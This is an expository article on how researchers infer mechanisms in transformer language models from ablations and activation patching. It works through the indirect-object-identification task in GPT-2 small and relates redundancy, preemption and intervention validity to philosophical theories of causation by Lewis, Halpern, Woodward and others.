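# Inferring mechanism from ablations and interventions on neural network components

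## Ablation and patching, and what they are used to prove

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its basic experiment resembles a lesion study in neuroscience. Researchers remove or overwrite one part of the network, rerun the network on the same input, and use the change in output to infer what the part normally does. Ablation replaces the part's activation (the number or vector it outputs) with something that carries no information about the input. Activation patching replaces it with the same part's activation on a different input.

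That last step is the hard one, because even a flawless, repeatable experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion about the mechanism. Understanding how requires knowing a little about the network being studied, which in most of this research is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in a text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Along the way each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as a vector for the token plus a vector for its position. The layers then add to it in order. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and every head and every MLP computes a vector from the stream as it stands and adds the result back in. After $L$ layers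 the stream is a plain sum,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. No component (a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or any other part that researchers can alter separately) erases what an earlier one added, though it can add the opposite and so cancel it.

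An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at this and every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, which carry the information to be moved, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons.

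Layer normalisation centres the copy of the residual stream that each head or MLP reads and divides it by its own size, and it does the same once more at the end of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves this step out of its equations because for a fixed input it is close to a constant rescaling. That is reasonable for describing an unmodified network, but an ablation changes the vector that sets the divisor, so removing one component also slightly rescales the contributions of all the others.

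Finally, the model multiplies the normalised stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for each token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

### Mary, John and the logit difference

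Most of this literature shares an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small's correct answers alone cannot show whether its mechanism resembles this procedure.

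The usual score for this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, but the probability of that name averaged only 49% because other continuations were also possible. The logit difference excludes those continuations, as well as the effect of any component that raises both names equally, such as one that merely makes a name likely at this point in the sentence. Since the stream is a sum, the logit difference splits into one contribution per component, up to the final normalisation.

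### Removing an activation, or swapping it

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of three heads whose output Wang and colleagues found to increase the logit difference most strongly. To ablate it, one runs the model on the prompt and replaces the head's output with another vector before the run continues. The effect of the ablation is the resulting drop in logit difference. Wang and colleagues used the head's average output over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to". This average keeps what the sentences share, including their grammar, but loses the information about who gave what to whom. Other researchers use zeros, the head's output on some other input, or a constant tuned to do the least damage, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

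Activation patching needs a pair of inputs. The clean input is the original prompt. For a corrupted input one can change the giver, "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John" and the logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John") turns negative. Researchers run the model on one input, store its activations, and then run it on the other while overwriting a chosen activation with the stored one. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is denoising, and the question is whether the logit difference climbs back. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run is noising, and the question is whether it falls. A common way to report denoising is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

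$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In a hypothetical example where the clean prompt gives 3.5, the corrupted prompt gives −3.5 and the patched run gives 0.7, the patch has recovered 4.2 of the 7-point difference, or 60%.

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as an advantage over ablation, because the researcher chooses which property to vary and holds the others fixed. For example, if a head only makes names in general more likely, its output is much the same on both prompts about Mary and John, so patching it changes almost nothing, though setting it to zero might still ruin the model's completion.

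Overwriting head 9.9 alters the output along several routes, because the head's vector stays in the stream until the unembedding and also changes what the later MLPs and the heads in layers 10 and 11 receive. The direct effect counts only the contribution of the head's own vector, with every later component held at its activation from the unaltered run. The total effect lets all later components respond. Some heads affect the output almost entirely through later components. Wang and colleagues found four that act through the queries of heads like 9.9, steering those heads' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". They introduced path patching, which passes a change along chosen connections only, to separate the routes. Their direct path freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLPs respond, so their "direct" is a little looser than the definition above.

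The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's influence passes through some intermediate variable. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat every component as such a mediator between input and output, and define the indirect effect as

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

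where $m$ is the score, $z_1$ the value the component takes by itself on input $x$, and $do(z = z_2)$ means that the researcher sets it to $z_2$ by hand. The terms are easy to mix up. What is indirect here is the effect of the input, which passes through the component; with all later components free to respond, the same quantity is the component's total effect.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out a behaviour. Ablation is part of the definition, since Wang and colleagues compute a circuit's output by ablating everything outside it and running what is left. A circuit's faithfulness is how well this output reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Their circuit for the IOI task has 26 attention heads, including backups that take over only when other heads are ablated.

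### From removal to necessity

Users of these methods all reason in much the same way, which Barez and colleagues summarise in two lines. A component $S$ is necessary for a behaviour $B$ if "Remove S ⇒ B disappears", and sufficient if "Only S is active ⇒ B occurs". They test necessity by ablation, and sufficiency by copying the clean activation of $S$ into a corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour emerges. Both properties are matters of degree. The necessity score is one minus the ratio of the behaviour's score after ablation to its score before, so an ablation that took the IOI logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89 would give 0.75. The sufficiency score is the share of the original score that remains when everything except $S$ is ablated. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in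 a behaviour.

The word "only" means something different in each of the two sufficiency tests. When researchers denoise head 9.9, they patch in the activation it computed in the clean run, after earlier components had found the repeated name and steered the head to "Mary". The patch therefore includes the effects of those components. If researchers instead ablate everything outside head 9.9 and let it compute its own output, the steering is gone. A head can easily pass the first test and fail the second, so researchers who call a head "sufficient" need to say which test they used.

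In Heimersheim and Nanda's more careful wording, denoising shows that the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising shows that they are necessary to maintain it, but neither implies the other. A theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows such a gap in an idealised model. The proof constructs cases with two or more components in which patching any single one reverses the model's decision but ablating any single one does not. The decision has a margin of 1 and each ablation removes only 1/2, while a patch does more because it inserts the value from an input with the opposite answer. A researcher who used only one method would therefore judge every component decisive or every component dispensable, depending on whether they patched or ablated.

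Published claims often go further than either test allows. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which an experiment shows that changing a set of components shifts the output on average over some prompts, and the paper then calls that set "the" mechanism. Showing that the mechanism is unique would require ruling out other pathways. Showing that it is necessary, as they define the term, would require showing that the output for a particular input would have been different without those components. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They sorted claims partly by their verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure reflects loose wording more than wrong findings.

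Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that activation patching assumes that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the score reflects the property the claim is about. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. Their list of assumptions is more useful than their counts, because they picked the ten papers by hand and only one person coded them. Their larger audit of 30 papers used little more than titles and abstracts, where a section on assumptions is unlikely to appear.

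### An effect, some information, an operation

"Head 9.9 is part of the mechanism" can mean at least three things, each needing different evidence. The weakest is that the component affects the output, which is what ablation and patching measure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts activation patching, path patching and many circuit ablations in one class, claims that some internal part causally supports a behaviour. A large effect can still be uninformative. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the IOI task well unless the first was missing. This doesn't show that the first MLP has anything to do with indirect objects, because it may simply prepare every word for the layers above it.

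A stronger claim is that the component carries certain information, for instance that "John" has occurred twice. The traditional evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses. They cite language models that encode linguistic properties irrelevant to their training task, and probes whose accuracy does not track how much a property matters for behaviour. Patching gives better evidence of use, since a patch that flips the answer shows that the activation carries some difference between the two inputs and that later components respond to it. However, it does not show which difference. In the pair above, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" and also from the first name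 to the second, so a successful patch does not show whether the activation carries the name or its position.

Most people want to claim that the component performs a certain operation. The drop after ablating head 9.9 fits a head that copies "Mary" into the output, but it fits equally well a head that suppresses "John" or one that passes a signal to a later head that does the copying. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the copying idea separately, without ablation. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what the head outputs, and checked whether the same name appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did so more than 95% of the time for head 9.9 and its two companions, against less than 20% for an average head. Hu and colleagues recommend the same general approach of stating what the component is supposed to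 do, then deriving from that which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

Even the weakest of these claims can go wrong in four ways. First, components can be redundant: if several can each produce the behaviour, removing any one of them changes little, and all of them look unimportant. Second, an intervention can create off-distribution activations, internal states that the network never reaches on ordinary inputs, and its output in these states may have little to do with how it normally works. Third, an intervention can be fat-handed, meaning that it changes the output by some route other than the variable it was meant to change. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists one such case, activating a dormant pathway, among its warnings about successful patches. Fourth, results depend on the inputs and the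 scoring. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes of recent work that the outcome can change with the replacement value, the metric or the reference distribution, which researchers often leave unstated.

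## Theory: redundant causes and what single removals miss

When ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, inferring that the component plays no part in the behaviour relies on a definition of cause that philosophers have spent fifty years repairing. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave the definition its modern form, in which e depends causally on c if both events happened and e would not have happened without c. Lawyers know this as the but-for test. An ablation carries out this test literally, because the researcher can remove c and rerun the network on the same input.

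Lewis accepted that dependence is enough for causation but denied that it is necessary, because an event can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it. Philosophers' examples of this have close counterparts in neural networks.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. If the rocks arrive together, either would have been enough. This is overdetermination, where two or more active causes each suffice for the effect. Write ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "the bottle shatters", each 1 if true and 0 if false. The structural equation, which gives the value of one variable in terms of the others, is

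$$BS = \max(ST, BT).$$

Removing either throw alone leaves $BS$ at 1, so neither throw passes the but-for test, even though together they broke the bottle. Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinion about them.

Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. This is preemption: one cause produces the effect while a backup, which would have produced it, does not. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but neither throw passes the but-for test here either. The equation above has no way to express the difference, so Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a model with two more variables, $SH$ for "Suzy's rock hits" and $BH$ for "Billy's rock hits":

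$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT\,(1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

When both children throw, $SH = 1$ and $BH = 0$.

Lewis handled preemption by defining causation as a chain of dependences. This works for early preemption, where the preempting cause stops the backup before it starts. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) discusses a standard example in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's decision to fire, but it does depend on his bullet. If the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the supervisor would still have held back because the trainee had fired, and the victim would have lived. The bullet depends on the decision, so a chain of dependences connects the decision to the death.

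Suzy's throw has no such intermediate step. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's rock, which was already on its way, would have shattered the bottle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically.

### A network with two components

The same cases fit into a network with two components, $a$ and $b$, and the output $y = \max(a, b)$. Ablating a component sets it to 0. For overdetermination, let $a = b = 1$. For early preemption, let $a = 1$ and

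$$b = s\,(1 - a),$$

where $s$ is a separate input that equals 1 for now. This makes $b = 1 - a = 0$, so $b$ stays idle until something removes $a$. The table gives $y$ after each intervention.

| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $a$, hold $b$ at its original value | 1 | 0 |

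The two networks give the same output under every combination of removals. Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes them, because it measures the direct effect of $a$ by stopping $b$ from responding. In the preemption network, $a$ has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1. In the overdetermined network, both are 0. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a case of preemption.

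### Holding the backup still

Halpern's definition turns that last row into a general test. He and Judea Pearl had proposed a definition of actual cause (a cause in one particular case) in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In the version of 2015, a set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$, in a model $M$ with background conditions $u$, if three conditions hold:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
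2. There is a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and some other setting $x'$ of $X$, such that
$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi.$$
In words, changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at the values it actually had makes the outcome fail.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

For a network, $M$ is the computation and $u$ the input. If $W$ is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test.

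In the preemption network, $a = 1$ is a cause of $y = 1$, with $W = \{b\}$ held at 0. The idle $b$ is not a cause, because no change to it alters $y$. By the same reasoning, Suzy's throw is a cause, because the bottle survives if she does not throw and $BH$ is held at 0. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

In the overdetermined network, holding $b$ at its actual value of 1 keeps $y$ at 1 when $a$ changes, so $a$ alone is not a cause, and neither is $b$. The pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of" a cause. The earlier versions of the definition counted each member as a cause by itself, because they allowed $W$ to take values that it did not actually have. Halpern grants that this has some appeal. But the 2015 version distinguishes cases where either variable would have been enough from cases where both were needed, and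 it counts each variable as a cause by itself only in the latter.

All of these results depend on which variables the model contains. To see how much, compute the same maximum in a slightly different way, with a hidden neuron $h$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad y = b + h,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With $a = b = 1$, the hidden neuron is 0 and $y$ is simply a copy of $b$. Holding $h$ at 0 and removing $b$ makes $y$ fall to 0, so $b$ is now a cause and $a$ is not. What looked like overdetermination was preemption, with $a$ as the backup. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in which component is the cause on the same input, and a researcher who treats the part between the components and the output as a black box will miss the difference. Halpern found the same with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started,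 where adding variables for how the fire came about changes the answer. He considers this a strength, since whoever adds such variables presumably cares about the mechanism.

The case is harder if we drop $s$, so that $b = 1 - a$ on every input. The equations then also describe an engineer who throws a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track when the left-hand one would have brought it to the same place at the same time. Most philosophers deny that throwing the switch caused the arrival. But if the model has variables for the two tracks, the 2015 definition makes it a cause, because if we hold "the train took the left track" at false and undo the switch, the train never arrives. Halpern avoids this result by adding a condition that excludes abnormal scenarios, such as a train that takes neither track. Beckers points out that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have explained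 the difference between backups and switches in conflicting ways over a series of papers, so intuitions about such examples are poor evidence for any definition. In a network, the frozen-backup experiment shows that a head was on the route the computation took, but not whether the head computed the result or only determined which of two equally good routes was used.

The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply, because it requires only that *some* set $W$ exists, and there are exponentially many candidates. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, sets of heads. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) average over randomly sampled sets instead of searching for one. They concede that when the revealing sets are rare, sampling can take as much computation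 as searching.

### Splitting the credit

Another response to redundancy is to remove components in every combination and share out the credit. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, is the usual way to do it. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ components and $v(S)$ the output when the components in $S$ work normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

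$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average gain in output when $i$ starts working, over all the orders in which one could switch the components on. With two components there are two orders, so

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\bigr].$$

In the overdetermined network, $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and the other three outputs are 1, so $\phi_a = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac12$, and by symmetry $\phi_b = \tfrac12$. These values are sensible, and better than the zeros that single removals give.

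In the preemption network, ablating $a$ activates $b$, so $v(\{b\}) = 1$ there too. All four outputs are the same as before, and so are the Shapley values, one half each. The idle backup gets as much credit as the component that produced the output. Changing how the outputs are averaged cannot fix this, because any score computed from those four outputs alone must be the same for both networks. Neuroscientists who compute Shapley values from lesions face the same limit.

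Urbaniak and colleagues give the example of an imaginary bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies, and the bank rejects her. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man with the same score or a woman with a good one, so neither factor passes the but-for test. SHAP, a popular tool that computes Shapley values for the inputs of a machine-learning model, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. The actual-cause test holds fixed that Alice never failed a credit check and correctly identifies her gender as the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues blame SHAP's answer on its reliance on correlations, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the two-component example used interventions throughout and the idle component still got half the responsibility.

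The degree of responsibility that Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed in 2004 does distinguish the two networks. It equals $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables one must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. In overdetermination, $b$ must change from 1 to 0 before $y$ depends on $a$, so $a$ has a responsibility of $1/2$, as does $b$. In preemption, $b$ is already 0, so nothing has to change, and $a$ has a responsibility of 1 and $b$ a responsibility of 0.

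### AND, OR and ADDER

Whether patching finds a redundant cause depends on the direction of the patch. Take a clean run with $a = b = 1$ and a corrupted run with $a = b = 0$, and let the output be an AND, $y = \min(a, b)$. Noising either component in the clean run takes $y$ from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Denoising one component in the corrupted run leaves $y$ at 0 because the other input is still 0. If the output is instead an OR, $y = \max(a, b)$, noising one component leaves $y$ at 1, while denoising either one takes $y$ from 0 to 1.

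Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER, in which $y = a + b$ and both directions reveal both inputs. They argue that most methods for finding circuits use noising and therefore miss parts of OR gates. To test this, they built a tiny transformer with two attention heads whose outputs feed a function that acts as one of the gates. For OR, the function is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals 1 if at least one head contributes 1 to the sum $x$. They ran three automated methods on the transformer.

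With noising, all three found both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates. The OR gate gave different results for each method:

- ACDC deletes connections one at a time and keeps a deletion if the output barely changes. It found one of the two inputs. Once it has deleted one, the other becomes indispensable, so the order of the search decides which survives.
- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. It also found one input, depending on the random starting point.
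- EAP estimates every connection's effect from gradients while all the others stay intact. It found neither.

This explains why rerunning a method can give a different circuit. On GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues compared 30 circuits per method, each from a different random seed, and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For EdgePruning circuits of 5,000 connections on the indirect object task, pairs found by noising alone disagreed on about 510 more connections, on average, than pairs found by combining noising with denoising. For EAP the difference was only about 15, which is consistent with this explanation because a method that finds no OR inputs can't choose arbitrarily among them.

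The combined method also classifies connections by gate type. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. In the indirect object circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable parts, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. Removing the combined circuit also damaged performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising. But the combined circuit did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better, and Chen and colleagues admit that this makes its practical advantage hard to show. Their theory predicts this result, because one input from each OR gate is enough for full faithfulness. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit includes all the redundant parts.

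The label "OR" also applies to cases other than overdetermination. In the preemption network, a corrupted input with $a = 0$ and $s = 0$ gives $b = 0$ and $y = 0$. Denoising $a$ restores the output, and noising $a$ changes nothing because $b$ takes over. The sorting rule therefore classifies $a$'s connection to the output as OR, although only one cause was active. Neither denoising nor noising $a$ reveals $b$, whose activation is 0 in both runs. In all three gates, switching on another input never lowers the output, but this need not hold in real networks. The scheme therefore doesn't cover a backup that, like $b$, shuts down when the main component works.

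Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, proposes ablating active components and also forcing high activations into idle ones. Setting $b$ to 1 on the corrupted input produces $y = 1$, which reveals $b$ as a possible cause. Mueller also suggests ablating again after each discovery to see which components start to matter. This works for backups, but it gives no starting point when several causes are active at once and ablating any one of them alone has no effect.

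When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. He noted that causes in networks usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect. Chen and colleagues' results largely agree, since ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than OR gates did. Their OR gates are the best evidence here that some simultaneous redundancy exists, though some of them may instead be a working component and its backup.

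### Dependence that does not carry through

Mueller also worries that dependence does not always carry along a chain. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been fine without it. The boulder is both a threat and a warning, and the two effects cancel. The boulder still caused the survival by Lewis's chain definition, which sounds absurd, but not by Halpern's, because without the boulder the hiker survives whichever other facts one holds fixed.

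Dependence can also fail to carry through a causal chain even when no effects cancel. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example in which $Z$ determines whether $X$ equals $A$ or $-A$, and $Y = |X|$. $X$ depends on $Z$, and $Y$ depends on $X$, but $Z$ can never affect $Y$ because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

Mueller's evidence from a real network comes from Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues had studied how it continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and looked for features that affect the logit difference. One important feature, in the attention output of layer 3, responds to sequences in which each item follows from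 the last. In their circuit, this feature had no inputs. Mueller reran their method with the feature's activation as the score instead of the logit difference. He found a circuit leading up to the feature, in which features for particular numbers feed features for sequences of numbers in any order, and these feed features for increasing sequences. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test texts more than counting.

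This is a good argument for changing the score when the question is how a network builds an intermediate result. But it is a single case, Mueller assigned the feature labels by hand, and he did not report whether the final prediction is independent of the number features. Those features could have dropped out of the original circuit because their effect on the output was too small to pass the cutoff.

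That difference matters for his general claim that dependence in neural networks will usually not be transitive. He draws on two sets of conditions under which Halpern proved that dependence is transitive. One set requires B to lie on every path from A to C, which rarely holds in a transformer because the residual stream carries A's output past any single later component. But this condition is sufficient, not necessary, so dependence may still be transitive when it fails. The other set requires particular values of A to produce particular values of B, which Mueller thinks unlikely because so many other neurons influence B. On a fixed input, however, the neurons that A does not affect have fixed values, so setting A determines B. Halpern's framework evaluates such statements relative to fixed background conditions, which makes the objection much weaker.

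Calculus gives a better idea of what to expect. For a small change to A in a smooth network,

$$\frac{dC}{dA} = \left.\frac{\partial C}{\partial A}\right|_{B} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial B}\,\frac{dB}{dA},$$

where the first term covers all the routes that bypass B and the second the route through it. If C depends on B and B on A, the second term is not zero. The sum can then be zero only if the routes cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence unless training had produced a mechanism to compensate. Backups are such a mechanism, and in the preemption network $y$ depends on the signal that $a$ sends it, and that signal on $a$, but $y$ does not depend on $a$. Ablations are also large changes, for which a later step may saturate or, like the absolute value, ignore the difference.

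Complete failures of transitivity are therefore probably less common than Mueller suggests, while small effects are very common. Suppose that removing A lowers B by 20%, that removing B lowers the output by 20%, and that the effects are linear and A affects the output only through B. Removing A then lowers the output by only 4%, and a method with a 5% cutoff keeps B and discards A. Mueller makes a similar point in response to the objection that influence in real networks comes in degrees. He notes that applying a threshold to find a circuit turns those degrees back into a yes or no. His practical advice still applies. An edge in a circuit diagram shows that one component affects the next, but researchers should not assume that the first component also affects the output.

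### When dependence is enough

Much of this may not matter to an engineer who wants to change a network and keep it working. If removing a head makes no difference, the engineer can remove it, whether it was idle, redundant or a cause by Halpern's definition. Mueller partly agrees, since knowing which components affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model.

The reply is right when the claim is about how much deleting a particular head lowers the score on a given kind of input, with the rest of the network free to respond. The total effect is exactly this quantity, and it includes any compensation by a backup. Holding the backup fixed would give the wrong number for such a claim.

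The effects of single removals do not predict the effect of several changes at once. A table of single removals can list both $a$ and $b$ as safe to delete when deleting both destroys the output. An engineer can avoid this by measuring again after each deletion. A single removal that has no effect also does not show that the component plays no role, which is what people usually want to know when they ask how a network works or whether it still has some capability. Even for editing, intervention effects are a less reliable guide than they seem. Mueller cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the places where interventions have the largest effects are not the best places to change what a model has learned.

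A backup that works on the tested inputs may fail on new ones. Beckers argues in the 2025 paper that it matters what would happen if an existing backup were ignored, because the causal model may be wrong and it is worth knowing which dependences would appear if some of its connections were missing. Researchers know a network's equations exactly, but they rarely know on which inputs a backup will work. In the preemption network, the backup needs $s = 1$. An engineer who deletes $a$ after testing only on such inputs will see no loss, but the output will drop to zero on the first input with $s = 0$.

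## Theory: what makes an intervention legitimate

In the two-component networks above, removing $a$ changed only $a$ and whatever responded to it. Experiments on real systems are rarely that clean. Drugs have side effects, and a vector that a researcher overwrites may encode several things at once. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out the conditions a manipulation must meet for its result to count as evidence about a cause, and philosophers of science still use his terms to debate the question.

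### Woodward's four conditions

Suppose that researchers want to know whether lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, and that they lower it with a pill. Let $X$ be a patient's blood pressure, $Y$ whether the patient has a stroke, and $I$ whether the researchers give the pill. In Woodward's definition, which Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) quote in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, $I$ is an intervention variable for $X$ with respect to $Y$ if it meets four conditions:

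1. $I$ causes $X$. The pill has to change blood pressure.
2. $I$ acts as a switch for all the other causes of $X$. Once a patient takes the pill, blood pressure depends on the pill alone and no longer on diet or stress.
3. Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$. The pill has no way of preventing strokes except by changing blood pressure.
4. $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ that acts by a path avoiding $X$. The researchers must not give the pill mainly to young patients, who have fewer strokes anyway.

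A blood pressure pill that also thins the blood violates the condition on paths. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, call such an intervention fat-handed, meaning that it causes the outcome along two or more paths. If strokes become rarer in a trial of this pill, the lower blood pressure may explain all, some or none of the reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an extreme case in which the drug itself does nothing, but patients recover through the placebo effect of being given it.

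The same trial is a good test of whether the pill prevents strokes, because the pill is fat-handed only as a way of changing blood pressure. Whether an intervention is fat-handed therefore depends on what it is meant to change and which outcome it is meant to affect.

Fat-handedness is separate from the switch condition. A pill whose only effect is to lower everyone's blood pressure by ten points is not fat-handed, but it breaks the switch condition because diet and stress still affect blood pressure. Similarly, overwriting a network activation cuts it off from its usual causes, whereas adding a vector to the activation leaves those causes in effect.

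The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a thinner notion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a setting intervention. One replaces the equation that determines $X$ with $X = x$ and leaves every other equation alone. Nothing in this definition concerns how anyone brings the change about, so there is no pill that could have side effects. On Woodward's approach, the natural measure of an effect is a difference between two settings of $X$ in the same circumstances $B$:

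$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}.$$

For an ablation, $x$ is the activation's normal value, $x'$ is its replacement and $B$ is the input. Ablating the same head with different replacement values measures different quantities, so two researchers can get different results without either making a mistake.

### Parts and wholes

Woodward wrote his conditions for causes and effects, but researchers who ablate a component often want to know whether it is part of the mechanism behind the network's behavior. Philosophers call this relation constitution, and most of them deny that it is causal, because a part's activity is included in the whole's activity and happens at the same time.

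The best-known account of constitution is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver proposed in 2007. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate it with the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. Cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops and their tissue collapses. The potassium release belongs to the folding mechanism if it is part of the plant's folding in space and time, if some intervention on the potassium changes the folding, and if some intervention on the folding changes the potassium. Blocking the potassium channels and touching the leaves seem to be the two experiments required. The equivalent experiments in a network are ablating a head to see whether the behaviour changes, and prompting the behaviour to see whether the head's activity changes.

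Baumgartner and Gebharter prove that the second experiment can never be an intervention in Woodward's sense. A plant cannot fold differently without some difference in its parts, so whatever causes the folding also causes a change in some part. If constitution is not causal, the folding does not cause that change, so the cause must reach the part by a separate path, which violates Woodward's condition on paths. Touching a mimosa, for example, is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, as is anything else that makes the leaves fold. Taken literally, Craver's account and Woodward's original conditions together imply that no mechanism has any components.

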